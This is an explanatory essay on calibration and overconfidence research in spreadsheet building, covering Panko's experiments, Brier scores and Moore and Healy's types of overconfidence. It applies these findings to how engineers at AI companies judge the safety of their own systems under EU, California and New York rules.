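# Eliciting Calibrated Confidence from Engineers Who Build AI Systems: What Spreadsheet Overconfidence Research Offers Safety Self-Assessment

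## Calibration and what a safety self-assessment asks of engineers

Companies that build advanced AI systems now publish their own judgements of how dangerous those systems are, and some of these judgements rest on the confidence of the engineers who built the systems. Research on spreadsheets has tested whether people's confidence in their own work is deserved. Panko (2003), in *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development*, found that students who had each built a spreadsheet alone put the chance of an error in it at 18% on average, when 86% of them had made one. The experimenter could make that comparison because he knew the right answers. An engineer judging the safety of an AI system usually has no such answers, so it is harder to check whether the engineer's confidence is deserved.

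Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. When a person is well calibrated, about 20% of the events to which they give a 20% chance happen. Suppose an engineer reviews 50 software components and estimates a 20% chance of a serious fault in each. If testers later find serious faults in 10 of them, the estimates were well calibrated. If they find serious faults in 30, the engineer was overconfident, having given each component an 80% chance of being sound when only 40% were. One component would not be enough to judge the engineer's calibration, because a 20% estimate can be accurate whether or not that component turns out to be faulty.

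Good calibration alone does not make a judgement useful. Someone who knows that a fifth of all components are faulty can write 20% against every one of them, be perfectly calibrated, and give no help in deciding which to inspect. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed a measure that rewards both calibration and the ability to tell cases apart, in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). For yes-or-no events the usual modern form, as given in the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores*, is

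$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{(f_1 - o_1)^2 + (f_2 - o_2)^2 + \dots + (f_N - o_N)^2}{N}$$

where N is the number of predictions, f is the probability stated for each event, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The engineer above scores 0.16 if 10 components are faulty and 0.40 if 30 are. Writing 50% against every component would have scored 0.25 in either case, so with 30 faults the engineer's opinion was worse than none.

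Brier's own version adds the squared gaps for both outcomes, rain and no rain, which doubles the figures. Brier scored ten actual forecasts from a period when it rained three times. Their score was 0.19, whereas forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.42, so the actual forecaster had some skill in telling wet days from dry ones.

Brier also wanted a score that forecasters could not game. A person who believes the chance of a fault is p, but states f, expects a modern Brier score of (f − p)² + p(1 − p). The lowest and best expected score comes when f equals p, so shading the number towards certainty only worsens the expected score. For safety work, though, the score is weak because it barely separates forecasts of rare disasters that anyone insuring the deployments would treat very differently. If one of 1,000 deployments ends in disaster, an engineer who called disaster impossible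 every time scores 0.001, and one who gave the correct 1 in 1,000 every time scores 0.000999.

### Three kinds of overconfidence and the hard-easy effect

Researchers have used "overconfidence" for several errors, and a person can make one without making another. Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), sorted them into three types. Overestimation is thinking one did better than one did, like a student who thinks they got five quiz answers right when they got three. Overplacement is wrongly ranking oneself above others, like a student who expects the best score in a class where half the others did better. Overprecision is being too sure of what one knows, and it usually shows up as ranges that are too narrow. When researchers ask people for ranges they are 90% sure contain some quantity, such as the length of the Nile, fewer than half of the ranges contain the true figure.

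An AI company could make any of these mistakes about a filter meant to block dangerous requests. Its engineers might think the filter stops 99% of them when it stops 90%, wrongly think it is better than a rival's, or put the share that slips through at between 1% and 2% when it is 10%. The error that matters most for a verdict of "safe" is putting the chance of being right higher than the record justifies, which is the plain sense of overconfidence. On yes-or-no questions, this error can't be divided into overestimation and overprecision. As Moore and Healy point out, someone who is too sure of having answered correctly has overrated both their performance and the precision of their knowledge. Overplacement is separate from the other two, and a company that has the best safeguards in the industry has not shown that they are good enough.

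People overrate themselves more on harder tasks because their confidence falls less than their accuracy. Panko describes this hard-easy effect as the most consistent finding in laboratory research on overconfidence. Moore and Healy found the same pattern when they had 82 students take 18 ten-question quizzes at three levels of difficulty and estimate their scores before seeing the answers.

| Quizzes | Average score | Average score students believed they had |
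|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 |

On the hard quizzes, the students thought they had answered about twice as many questions correctly as they actually had. On the easy ones, they slightly underestimated their scores.

Moore and Healy's explanation does not need vanity. Someone who has just finished a quiz has a prior expectation of the score, m, and a rough feeling for how it went, y. A sensible estimate mixes the two:

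$$\text{estimated score} = \alpha m + (1-\alpha)y$$

The weight α lies between 0 and 1 and grows as the feeling becomes less reliable. With an α of 0.2, a person who expected 5 and scored 1 will guess 1.8 on average. If the real score were 9, the guess would average 8.2.

If engineers reason in the same way, an engineer whose earlier projects went well and who has only weak evidence about the current one will rely on the past, and so will be overconfident when the current project is worse than usual. But engineers could in principle also be too cautious. Moore and Healy cite studies in which people overestimate small risks, such as the risk of dying in the coming year, and if serious failures of AI systems are rare, "safe" is usually the right answer. The hard-easy effect therefore justifies measuring engineers' confidence, but not marking down every favourable verdict.

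### Where developers assess themselves

A safety self-assessment is a developer's own judgement, published or internal, that its system's risk is below some level. Such judgements appear in system cards, which companies publish with a new model to describe its tests and results, and in risk reports, which rate the risks from a company's models and explain the ratings. They also appear in safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The evidence can include staff opinion, as when Anthropic surveyed its staff on whether AI could replace a junior researcher.

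The main claim of a safety case is often a plain yes or no. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, give the example "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". They observe that developers can rarely make such a claim unequivocally, and that a decision-maker will want to know how probable it is that the claim is true. They compare this to a weather forecaster predicting a sunny day. If such predictions have failed 1 time in 20, and the record is a fair guide to the future, the forecaster can be 95% confident in the next one. The analogy is good, but the 95% comes from a long run of forecasts checked against the actual weather, and AI developers have no comparable record. They also can't take a figure from an engineering standard. ISO 26262 for cars and DO-178C for aircraft software define how much assurance work a given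 level of risk demands. Barrett and colleagues note that no such standard exists for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, so each developer has to decide how much assurance work is enough.

The European Union and California now legally require self-assessment from the largest developers, and New York will from January 1, 2027. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate the models, assess and mitigate systemic risks (the Act's term for large-scale harms from such models), track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. Companies can use the *Code of Practice* (2025) from the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, to show that they comply. A company that signs the code commits to estimating the probability and severity of each systemic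 risk, deciding whether the risk is acceptable, and justifying that decision in a report to the AI Office.

The estimate can be a number or words, such as "moderate" or a pairing of "unlikely" with "high" impact. Signatories must also leave a safety margin for the limits of their own assessments, and the Code gives the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" as one example of such a limit. To account for that accuracy properly, a company would have to keep a calibration record.

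The Code also presumes that a larger company has allocated responsibility properly if, among other things, the executive responsible for supporting and monitoring risk management, including the risk assessments, does not also run research or product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to read these provisions, focuses on this measure because it most needs clarification. The separation applies to executives and does not prevent the engineers who built a model from supplying the evidence and opinions on which the assessment rests.

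California's SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these developers must assess catastrophic risk, for which the law sets thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. With each new model they must publish a summary of the assessment, its results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, all of which can go in a system card.

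SB 53 does not require developers to estimate the probability that their assessment is wrong. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. A developer that is sincerely overconfident on reasonable grounds therefore does not violate the law. New York's RAISE Act, whose final version the governor signed in March 2026, requires similar summaries and has a similar exception, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

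Outside checking has started in Europe. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how they had changed their risk assessments after recent safety incidents, according to a press report summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Uuk also covers an open letter whose signatories object that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' self-declarations and want the EU to build the capacity to verify them. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff in late July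 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). For now, most evidence about the accuracy of these assessments has to come from the companies that make them.

### Four conditions for scoring a judgement

Scoring a confidence judgement requires a precise claim, a numerical answer, many comparable cases and a known truth. A judgement that lacks one of these may still be correct, but no score can show that the confidence in it was justified.

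A claim is precise enough if people who disagree about it would agree on what would settle it. "This spreadsheet contains at least one wrong figure" meets that standard, but "does not pose unacceptable risk" doesn't, because readers differ over what risk they would accept. Barrett and colleagues suggest a more precise form, in which the developer claims that the probability of harm above a stated sum of money or number of lives is no more than a stated percentage. This avoids disagreement over "unacceptable", but the claim now contains its own probability, which is difficult to check.

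A 1987 spreadsheet experiment by Brown and Gould, which Panko recounts, shows why confidence ratings need to be numerical. Nine highly experienced builders made 27 spreadsheets, of which 63% contained errors, and on average the builders rated themselves "quite confident". They look overconfident, but we can't tell by how much, because "quite confident" was the fourth point on a five-point scale and, as Panko remarks, may have meant only moderate confidence. Panko asked for a percentage instead. The EU's Code permits verbal ratings, which have the same problem.

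Calibration can only be measured across a set of comparable judgements. Panko had 35 students work alone on the same task, so each spreadsheet could be right or wrong independently of the others. A frontier developer releases a handful of major models a year, each unlike the last, and at 95% confidence it would take 20 verdicts to expect one failure. Polling more engineers about the same model does not solve this, because all their answers are checked against a single outcome.

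That outcome also has to be established by someone other than the judge. Brier's forecasters could check whether it had rained. A year without a disaster is weak evidence that a safety verdict was right, since a system with a 10% yearly chance of causing a disaster will get through nine years in ten without one.

Known outcomes matter for learning as well as for scoring. Panko cites research in which expert bridge players, who see the result of every hand and analyse it, were well calibrated, while blackjack dealers, who have no need to reflect on the hands they deal, were no better calibrated at the game than lay people. But in Moore and Healy's study, students saw their results after each of the 18 quizzes, and their misjudgements did not steadily shrink. The students could not tell in advance how hard the next quiz would be, which may be why earlier results helped them so little. An engineer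 moving from one generation of AI model to the next may have much the same problem.

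## Spreadsheet builders estimating the chance of their own errors

The nine builders in Brown and Gould's 1987 experiment felt "quite confident", although 63% of their spreadsheets were wrong. Kruck and Sheetz's *Spreadsheet Accuracy Theory* reports that the builders were IBM professionals with one to five years of experience. Each built three spreadsheets from problems described in words, which they found simpler than the problems they dealt with at work, and all nine made at least one error.

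The share of wrong spreadsheets is 63% when the count includes omissions, where the builder left out something that should have been included. Kruck and Sheetz put the share at 44% because their figure excludes omissions, as Panko (2016) explains in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*. Five of the 27 spreadsheets were wrong only because something was missing. People rarely catch omissions, probably because a builder who rereads a spreadsheet sees only what is there.

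Nobody can score "quite confident", a 4 out of 5, for calibration, because it doesn't specify a success rate. If the builders meant that each spreadsheet had a 60% chance of being correct, their expected Brier score is 0.29, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have gotten by answering 50% every time. If they meant 90%, their expected score is 0.51. But if omissions don't count as errors, 56% of the spreadsheets were correct, so builders who meant 60% were almost perfectly calibrated. The same ratings could therefore reflect severe overconfidence or hardly any. Averaging them is also unreliable, since a 3 and a 5 average to a 4 only if the steps on the scale are equal, and different people may use the same words for different degrees of confidence.

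A rating scale can still show whether confident builders make fewer errors than doubtful ones. In *Hitting the Wall*, Panko (1996) tested this with 72 business students who worked out a bid to build a wall. The task needed only simple arithmetic, and 63% of the students rated its difficulty at 1 or 2 out of 5, yet 38% of the spreadsheets were wrong. The most common error was forgetting that each crew had two people. Students who made errors did not differ significantly from the others in confidence, and they found the task no harder. Only three of 36 questions distinguished the two groups at the 5% significance level, and chance alone would produce about two.

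The students also had trouble finding their errors when they looked again. Panko spent 20 minutes teaching them how to check a spreadsheet, then gave their own spreadsheets back without telling them whether they contained errors. Of the 19 students whose spreadsheets were wrong, three corrected them.

Takaki (2005), in *Self-efficacy, confidence, and overconfidence as contributing factors to spreadsheet development errors*, found that among highly confident builders, those with high self-efficacy, meaning a belief in their own ability to do this kind of work, made fewer errors than those without it. A builder's view of their general skill may therefore help a manager predict errors even when their confidence in a particular spreadsheet does not.

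### Asking for a percentage

Panko asked builders for a probability so that he could compare their answers with an error rate. His 80 participants were undergraduates studying management information systems at a state university, participating for extra credit. All had taken one course that taught spreadsheets and another that used them heavily. He excluded accounting and finance students, who had specialised knowledge of the task. He randomly assigned 35 participants to work alone and the other 45 to work in 15 groups of three, with one computer per group.

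Students built a spreadsheet to forecast two years of income for a company that sells microwave slow cookers to restaurants, using a paragraph of facts about prices, sales, wages, materials, rent and tax. The problem has one correct answer, a profit after tax of $104,250 in the first year and $172,650 in the second. But mistakes are easy to make. For example, the text gives rent by the month and everything else by the year. A student who enters one month's rent for the whole first year would overstate that year's profit by $24,750, and the spreadsheet would still look normal.

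After building a spreadsheet, each student estimated the probability, from 0% to 100%, that they or their group had made an error. Panko calls this estimate the expected error probability. The students also estimated how often other people working alone and in groups would make errors.

| | Students working alone | Students in groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate for own spreadsheet | 18% | 13% |
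| Median estimate for own spreadsheet | 10% | 5% |
| Average estimate for others working alone | 22% | 33% |
| Average estimate for other groups | 10% | 21% |
| Spreadsheets that actually had errors | 86% | 27% |

Of the 35 students who worked alone, 30 (86%) made errors. All 35 had estimated their chance of making an error at below 86%, and at least half had estimated it at 10% or less. The sample is small, but the 95% confidence interval for the true error rate, about 71% to 94%, is still far above the estimates of at least half the students.

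Overplacement, the belief that one is better than others, explains little of this gap. Students working alone put their own chance of error at 18% and other students' at 22%, a difference of four percentage points, but they underestimated their own chance by 68 points. They were almost as wrong about their classmates as about themselves, so their main mistake was underestimating how easily anyone could get this task wrong. They also correctly expected groups to do better than individuals, but they expected a difference of 12 points when the actual difference was 59.

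When Panko showed the results to one class, the students were amazed. He asked those who had worked alone to raise a hand if they thought they were among the 18% who had done the task correctly, and well over half did. If that class was typical, most of those who raised a hand had made an error. The 18% figure doesn't match the 86% error rate, which leaves only 14% correct. It may come from an earlier report by Panko and Halverson, for which Kruck and Sheetz list an error rate of 82% for students working alone.

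A show of hands in front of classmates is weak evidence of what people privately believe, and Panko gives no exact count. Still, these students had just learned how rarely people succeeded, and most of them seem to have believed that they had succeeded themselves. This is reason to doubt that telling builders the base rate after they have finished will lower their confidence much. In his next experiment, Panko gave the warning before participants started.

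### Scoring the estimates

The Brier score shows how costly the misjudgement was. Suppose that every student working alone had given the average answer of 18%. The 86% who made errors would each score 0.82², and the 14% who did not would each score 0.18²:

$$0.86 \times 0.82^2 + 0.14 \times 0.18^2 \approx 0.58$$

Someone who knew nothing about spreadsheets and always said 50% would have scored 0.25, and someone who knew the base rate and always said 86% would have scored 0.12. The students' estimates scored more than twice as badly as always saying 50%.

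About 0.46 of the 0.58 comes from miscalibration (the square of the 68-point gap). The other 0.12 comes from not knowing which five students would succeed, and even someone who knew the base rate would still have scored 0.12.

This calculation uses the average estimate for every student, although the estimates varied. If every student had given the median estimate of 10%, the score would have been 0.70. Variation among the estimates also worsens a Brier score, unless the students who gave higher estimates were the ones who made the errors. Panko reports averages and doesn't pair each student's estimate with their result, so 0.58 illustrates the scale of the problem but is not the students' actual score.

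The same calculation for the groups gives a very different picture.

| Everyone's answer | Score, working alone | Score, groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| The average estimate (18% or 13%) | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| The true base rate (86% or 27%) | 0.12 | 0.20 |

Members of groups did slightly better than a person who always said 50%, and almost as well as one who knew the base rate. They were more confident than the students working alone, with a lower average estimate of the chance of error, and they scored better because far fewer of their spreadsheets were wrong.

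### Groups were more accurate, and surer of themselves

Panko concludes that groups were overconfident too, since their members expected a 13% chance of error and 27% of the groups erred. The evidence is much weaker than for individuals, because there were only 15 groups, of which four erred. If each group had a 13% chance of error, four or more of the 15 would still err about one time in eight.

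The published significance level for this comparison, below 0.0001, makes the result look far more certain than it is. Panko tested whether the actual error rate fell within the 95% confidence interval around the average estimate, a method he calls standard but imperfect. The test allows for chance variation in the 45 members' estimates but treats the error rate as exactly known, even though it comes from 15 spreadsheets. This hardly matters for the students working alone, because the gap between their estimates and their actual error rate is so wide, but it makes the result for the groups suggestive rather than firm.

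Other research does suggest that working together raises confidence. *An Examination of Decision Confidence and Illusion of Control* (Mathiyalakan, 2008) cites a study by Sniezek and Henry in which groups were more confident in their decisions than individuals. That extra confidence is harmless if the group is also more accurate, so a manager needs to know how much working in a group improves accuracy.

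Working in groups reduces some kinds of spreadsheet error more than others. For *Are Two Heads Better than One (At Reducing Spreadsheet Errors)?*, Panko and Halverson (1996) had 132 business students do an earlier version of the income-statement task alone, in pairs or in fours. Errors turned up in 79% of the spreadsheets built alone, 78% of those built in pairs and 64% of those built in fours. The groups were very good at eliminating omissions and did well with logic mistakes that one member could easily demonstrate to the others. They did badly with logic mistakes that are hard to demonstrate, which Panko and Halverson call Cassandra errors, after the prophetess nobody believed. Typing errors often got through because they happened in an instant, while the other members were looking away.

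Groups of four got almost two-thirds of those spreadsheets wrong, while groups of three in the later experiment got 27% wrong. The later task was easier for groups, perhaps because Panko had removed a calculation about a capital purchase that most students could not do. Yet students working alone did no better on the new version than on the old one. Both experiments had too few groups for 27% to be a reliable estimate for teams in general.

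In *An Experiment In Collaborative Spreadsheet Development*, Panko and Halverson (2001) also found that groups of three made 78% fewer errors than individuals. This was a smaller improvement than they thought possible from a nominal group analysis, which estimates what a group could achieve by combining the results of people who worked separately. The groups most likely to make errors were those with the smoothest work, the members most satisfied with how they got on, and the loosest leadership, so a team's feeling that a project went well was, if anything, a sign of more errors.

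A safety team that reviews its own system may have the same weakness with Cassandra errors. If one engineer has a correct doubt but cannot easily prove it, the team may end up wrong and more confident than its members would have been separately. The spreadsheet experiments make this a reasonable worry, although the students had no formal procedure for recording dissent, which a company can adopt.

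### A ratio of confidence to accuracy

Thorne, Ball and Lawson (2004), in *A novel approach to formulae production and overconfidence measurement*, argued that no satisfactory statistical measure of overconfidence existed, and they proposed one. They gave 57 students five increasingly difficult tasks that involved writing spreadsheet formulas to turn marks into grades. The first formula only had to print "pass" or "fail", while later ones had to sort students into several grades with boundaries that could change. Afterwards the students rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and the difficulty from 1 (impossibly hard) to 5 (trivially easy).

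Thorne and colleagues average the two ratings and divide by a mark for accuracy. The mark is 5 for no errors, 4 for one, 3 for two, 2 for three, and 1 for four or more:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{0.5 \times \text{confidence} + 0.5 \times \text{difficulty rating}}{\text{accuracy mark}}$$

A student who rates both their confidence and the difficulty at 4, and makes three errors, has an average rating of 4 and an accuracy mark of 2, so their ratio is 2. A ratio of 1 means perception matched performance, above 1 means overconfidence, and below 1 means underconfidence.

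This simple measure averages two different judgements, how confident students are of being right and how easy the task seemed. A student who is certain of being right (5) on a task that seemed impossibly hard (1) has an average rating of 3, as does a student with no confidence (1) on a task that seemed trivially easy (5). If each makes two errors, both get a ratio of 1, which counts as perfect self-knowledge, although they made opposite predictions. How hard a task feels is worth recording, but it is not an estimate of the chance of error.

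The printed formula also doesn't match the description. Thorne and colleagues give the ratio as the perceived error rate divided by the actual error rate. Overconfident people expect fewer errors than they make, so they would score below 1 by this formula, but Thorne and colleagues write that they score above 1. The description is correct only if both numbers rise with accuracy, as the ratings and marks do.

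A deeper fault is that the ratio's scale partly determines the result. The lowest possible average rating is 1, so anyone who makes four or more errors gets a ratio of at least 1 and can't register as underconfident. For anyone who makes no errors, the rating is divided by 5, so the ratio can't exceed 1 and they can't register as overconfident. Students averaged four mistakes per question when they wrote formulas, and 0.3 in a second round, when they instead supplied examples of marks that would earn each grade. Thorne and colleagues found overconfidence with formulas and a near-perfect match with examples. The students may well have been overconfident about their formulas, but the scale would have biased the results in that direction however confident they felt.

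An experimenter can avoid all of these problems by asking for the probability of an error in each formula and computing a Brier score. Each probability is a prediction about a single formula, and the experimenter can check it against whether that formula works.

### Would experienced builders judge themselves better?

An obvious objection to Panko's experiment is that his builders were students. None had extensive experience building spreadsheets at work, and they had nothing to lose if their forecasts for a slow-cooker company were wrong. A professional might take more care, or be better at knowing when to worry.

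Panko replies that experience makes little difference to error rates. He says that in a study he ran with Sprague, undergraduates and MBA students with and without work experience had almost identical error rates on the wall task. The income-statement task allows the same comparison. In the table, "experienced" means at least 250 hours of spreadsheet work.

| Share of spreadsheets with errors | Undergraduates | All MBA students | Experienced MBA students |
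|---|---|---|---|
| Income statement, earlier version | 79% | 57% | 56% |
| Wall bid | 37% | 30% | 24% |

These figures, reported by Panko and Halverson and by Kruck and Sheetz, are too different to call "almost identical". Experienced builders did better than undergraduates on both tasks. On the income statement, they also made mistakes in 0.9% of their cells, compared with 5.6% for undergraduates working alone. Experience may not explain the difference, though, because the MBA students as a whole had a cell error rate of 1.0%. The samples are also small, and the 24% for experienced builders on the wall task represents four of 17 spreadsheets.

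Panko takes a more moderate position in his 2016 review. He uses research on human error in several fields to argue that inexperienced people make at most about twice as many errors as experienced ones, and that the benefit of experience levels off after about six months. If experience had halved the students' error rate from 86% to 43%, an estimate of 18% would still have been much too low. Inexperience could therefore explain part of the gap between confidence and accuracy, but it can't easily explain all of it.

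That argument assumes that experienced builders would give the same estimates as students. These comparisons cover errors, not confidence, so they don't test this. Experience might make people more cautious, or it might raise their confidence faster than their accuracy. Brown and Gould asked professionals about their confidence, but on a scale that can't be converted into a probability. As Panko notes, spreadsheet builders rarely get the kind of feedback that keeps expert bridge players well calibrated, because few test their finished work, even though close audits have found errors in most of the working spreadsheets examined.

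A smaller objection is that Panko's question was ambiguous. He asked students whether they had "made an error" when building the spreadsheet. Some may have thought only of serious errors, while others may have counted mistakes they had already corrected, which should have raised their estimates. Panko suggests asking future participants for the chance that the spreadsheet is correct, to see whether the wording changes their answers.

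### Could the gap be a statistical artefact?

The task was hard, and random error in people's answers can by itself produce overconfidence on hard tasks. Mathiyalakan describes a study by Soll, who proposed that random error is a major cause of overconfidence and found that most people's reports were accurate apart from a good deal of random error. Suppose students know that 86% of people fail a task but are careless when they estimate their own chance of failing. Their estimates can be at most 14 points too high but up to 86 points too low, so on average they will be too low, and the students will look overconfident. On a task that only 14% fail, the same carelessness would make people look underconfident, so researchers could find a hard-easy effect even if no one were biased.

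Carelessness can't explain Panko's result, however. If all 35 students had picked a number between 0 and 100 at random, they would have averaged about 50%. They averaged 18%, and at least half of them said 10% or less. Random answers could have pulled the average down from 86% towards 50%, but something else must have pulled it so far below that.

Moore and Healy's model, in which people combine a prior expectation with a rough feeling for how the task went, explains this better. Suppose students expected a 10% chance of error before they started, and that a perfectly accurate feeling would have corresponded to 86%. To arrive at 18%, they must have given about 90% of the weight to the prior expectation, which means they learned almost nothing from building the spreadsheet about whether it was correct.

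On this account, the same students would have been well calibrated, or even too pessimistic, on a task that few people fail. The size of the gap therefore depends on the task. In Panko's later warning experiment, students who got no warning were only about 20 points too optimistic on the easier wall task. An AI company could not subtract the first experiment's 68-point gap from its engineers' stated confidence.

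Building a spreadsheet teaches people little about their own errors. In *Are We Overconfident in Our Understanding of Overconfidence?*, Panko moves away from his earlier emphasis on overconfidence and proposes what he calls risk blindness, meaning that people are mostly unaware of their errors when they make them. Builders therefore have experience only of the mistakes they catch. Catching mistakes can even make people more confident. Panko cites a ship-handling simulator study in which skilled watch officers repeatedly came dangerously close to other vessels and grew more confident in their skill each time they avoided a collision. Spreadsheet builders who find and fix three errors may likewise conclude that they are good at finding errors, when those three might equally be a sign that there are more.

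If this is right, asking builders to think harder about whether they made a mistake will not help much, because they have little evidence to consider. They would need information from outside their own experience, such as a test of the finished spreadsheet or the error rate of other people who attempted the same task.

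## Warning spreadsheet builders how often others had failed

Panko's second experiment gave builders this kind of outside information before they started work. Sixty students with the same background as before took part, but Panko excluded five because they had skipped the confidence questions or their files were unreadable. The remaining 55 each built two spreadsheets in random order. One was the wall bid, and the other was a harder version of the income statement that restored the capital purchase Panko had cut from the first experiment.

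After reading each task, 28 of the students read a warning in bold type that gave the share of earlier students who had got it wrong: 80% for the income statement and 40% for the wall. The other 27 got no warning. All of the students estimated the chance that they would make an error, built the spreadsheet, and estimated the chance again. Panko later questioned a dozen students, and the seven of them who had received the warning all remembered what it meant.

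| | No warning (27 students) | Warning (28 students) |
|---|---|---|
| **Income statement:** estimated chance of error before building | 40% | 60% |
| Estimate after building | 30% | 52% |
| Spreadsheets actually wrong | 85% | 68% |
| **Wall bid:** estimated chance of error before building | 34% | 53% |
| Estimate after building | 31% | 34% |
| Spreadsheets actually wrong | 52% | 46% |
| **Both tasks:** average estimate before building | 37% | 56% |
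| Average estimate after building | 31% | 43% |
| Students with both spreadsheets right | 7% | 25% |

Before building, the warned students' average estimate was 19 points higher than the others' (p = 0.008). After building, the difference shrank to 12 points and was no longer significant at the 5% level (p = 0.07).

The warned students seem to have responded more to being warned than to the number in the warning. Their estimates were 20 points above the unwarned students' on the income statement, where they had read that 80% had failed, and 19 points above on the wall, where they had read that 40% had failed. Their first estimate for the wall, 53%, was even higher than the 40% they had read. They rated the income statement as much riskier than the wall only after building, and the unwarned students never did. They may have remembered the two numbers, or the warning may have made them notice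 which task was giving them trouble.

### Did the warning prevent errors?

The share of students who got both spreadsheets right rose from 7% without the warning (about two of 27) to 25% with it (about seven of 28). Panko's text gives the significance level of this difference as 0.40, which would mean that chance could easily explain it, but his table gives 0.040. The table must be correct, because his test statistic, z = 1.78, corresponds to about 0.04 on a one-sided test, which counts only chance differences in the predicted direction. A two-sided test gives about 0.08. Fisher's exact test, which suits such small counts better, gives 0.08 one-sided and 0.14 two-sided. If one fewer warned student had succeeded, the difference would not have been significant at the 5% level even on Panko's own test.

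The improvement looks smaller when counted by spreadsheet instead of by student. The percentages in the table imply that the unwarned students got 37 of 54 spreadsheets wrong (69%) and the warned students 32 of 56 (57%), so the warning cut the error rate by about a sixth. Most of the improvement came on the income statement. The difference on the wall task, 52% versus 46%, could easily be due to chance.

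In 2003 Panko called the result encouraging, though too small to make spreadsheet development safe. By 2014 he was describing the reduction in errors as "minimal". Both descriptions fit the same data, which aren't enough to distinguish a useful effect from a very small one.

If the warning did help, it may have kept students checking for longer. Takaki suggests that overconfident builders stop looking for errors too early. In Takaki's dissertation, a group of builders who thought aloud as they worked did very little testing. Panko didn't record how long his students spent checking, so this explanation is a guess.

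### How overconfident were they?

Panko compares the students' estimates with failure rates of 93% and 75%, and remarks that no estimate came anywhere near them. That comparison exaggerates the overconfidence, because each estimate refers to one spreadsheet, while the failure rates must be the shares of students who got at least one spreadsheet wrong. His table labels the rates "both incorrect", but that can't be right, since only 52% of the unwarned students got the wall wrong.

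Someone who sees a 31% risk in each of two spreadsheets, and treats the risks as independent, should expect to get at least one wrong with probability

$$1 - (1 - 0.31)^2 \approx 0.52$$

The unwarned students' estimates therefore imply a 52% chance of failing at least once, but 93% of the students did. They were still badly overconfident, by 41 points instead of 62. The gap is similar for single spreadsheets, where the average estimate was 31% and the error rate was 69%.

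On the same basis, the warned students expected to get 56% of their spreadsheets wrong before they started, and they got 57% wrong. By the time they had finished, their estimate had dropped to 43%. Students had more information after building the spreadsheets, but their estimates were worse. If every student had given their group's average answer for each task, the Brier score would have worsened from 0.31 before building to 0.36 after for the unwarned students, and from 0.24 to 0.25 for the warned students.

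The near-perfect 56% may be partly luck, because the warned students were somewhat too optimistic about the income statement and too pessimistic about the wall. Politeness may also have played a part. The experimenter announced that some students had information in bold and should read it carefully, and a student who has just read that 80% fail may write down a high number because it seems expected. Politeness could explain high estimates, but it would not make the spreadsheets more accurate.

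### Why confidence rose during the work

Across all the students, the average estimate fell from 49% before building to 38% afterwards, a drop that chance can't plausibly explain. When well-calibrated people revise their estimates as they work, the revisions should roughly cancel out across a group, because those whose work goes badly become more worried and those whose work goes well become less so. A general fall suggests either that the first estimates were too high, which on average they were not, or that the students took something as good news that wasn't.

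The students' final estimates were much too low, but some students may have had good reason to lower them. Panko first asked whether they *would* make an error, and they may have counted errors that they expected to catch and fix, then lowered their estimates once they had fixed them.

Panko's explanation is the false sense of skill that comes from catching errors, as with the watch officers in the ship simulator. How reassuring the caught errors should be depends on how good the builder is at catching them. If a builder catches a share d of all errors, and has caught c so far, a rough estimate of the number left is

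$$\text{errors left} \approx c \times \frac{1-d}{d}$$

A builder who has caught three errors probably has about two left if they catch 60% of errors, and about seven left if they catch 30%. The two cases look the same to the builder, so catching three errors is reassuring only if the builder had some reason to expect about three in total.

The share of errors people catch also depends heavily on the kind of error. *Thinking is Bad* (Panko, 2008) gives rough detection rates of 85% to 99% for slips such as typing mistakes, 40% to 60% for wrong formulas, and close to zero for errors in the overall model, which include omissions. A builder will probably notice a mistyped wage but probably won't notice forgetting that each wall crew has two people. The satisfaction of fixing the wage could then make the finished bid feel safer than it is.

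Time spent checking can have the same effect. In his 2016 review, Panko describes an unpublished study in which developers often said they couldn't see how their spreadsheet could contain an error, because they had spent "so much time" testing it. When asked whether testing had taken 20% to 40% of their time, a share he considers realistic for serious work, they typically said that would be crazy.

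More recent evidence suggests that checking does not always raise confidence. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) found almost no relationship between the number of ways in which researchers checked AI-written code and their confidence in evaluating it (r = 0.05). Their confidence was more strongly correlated with their belief that they could have done the task alone (r = 0.30) and with their trust in the tool (r = 0.33). The survey counted kinds of checking, not errors caught, so it doesn't contradict Panko's explanation. But it suggests that people's confidence in a piece of work may depend more on what they believed beforehand than on how they checked it.

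Appearance matters too. Reithel, Nichols and Robinson (1996), whose experiment Panko describes, showed people four spreadsheets, short or long and plainly or nicely formatted, and asked how much they trusted each. Confidence was modest for three of them and much higher for the long, well-formatted one. Good formatting may be some evidence of a careful builder. Length should count the other way, though, because every additional formula is another chance to go wrong. (Lay arithmetic about this is poor: Panko's own students put the chance of an error in a single cell at 12.5%, which is impossible to square with their estimates for whole spreadsheets.)

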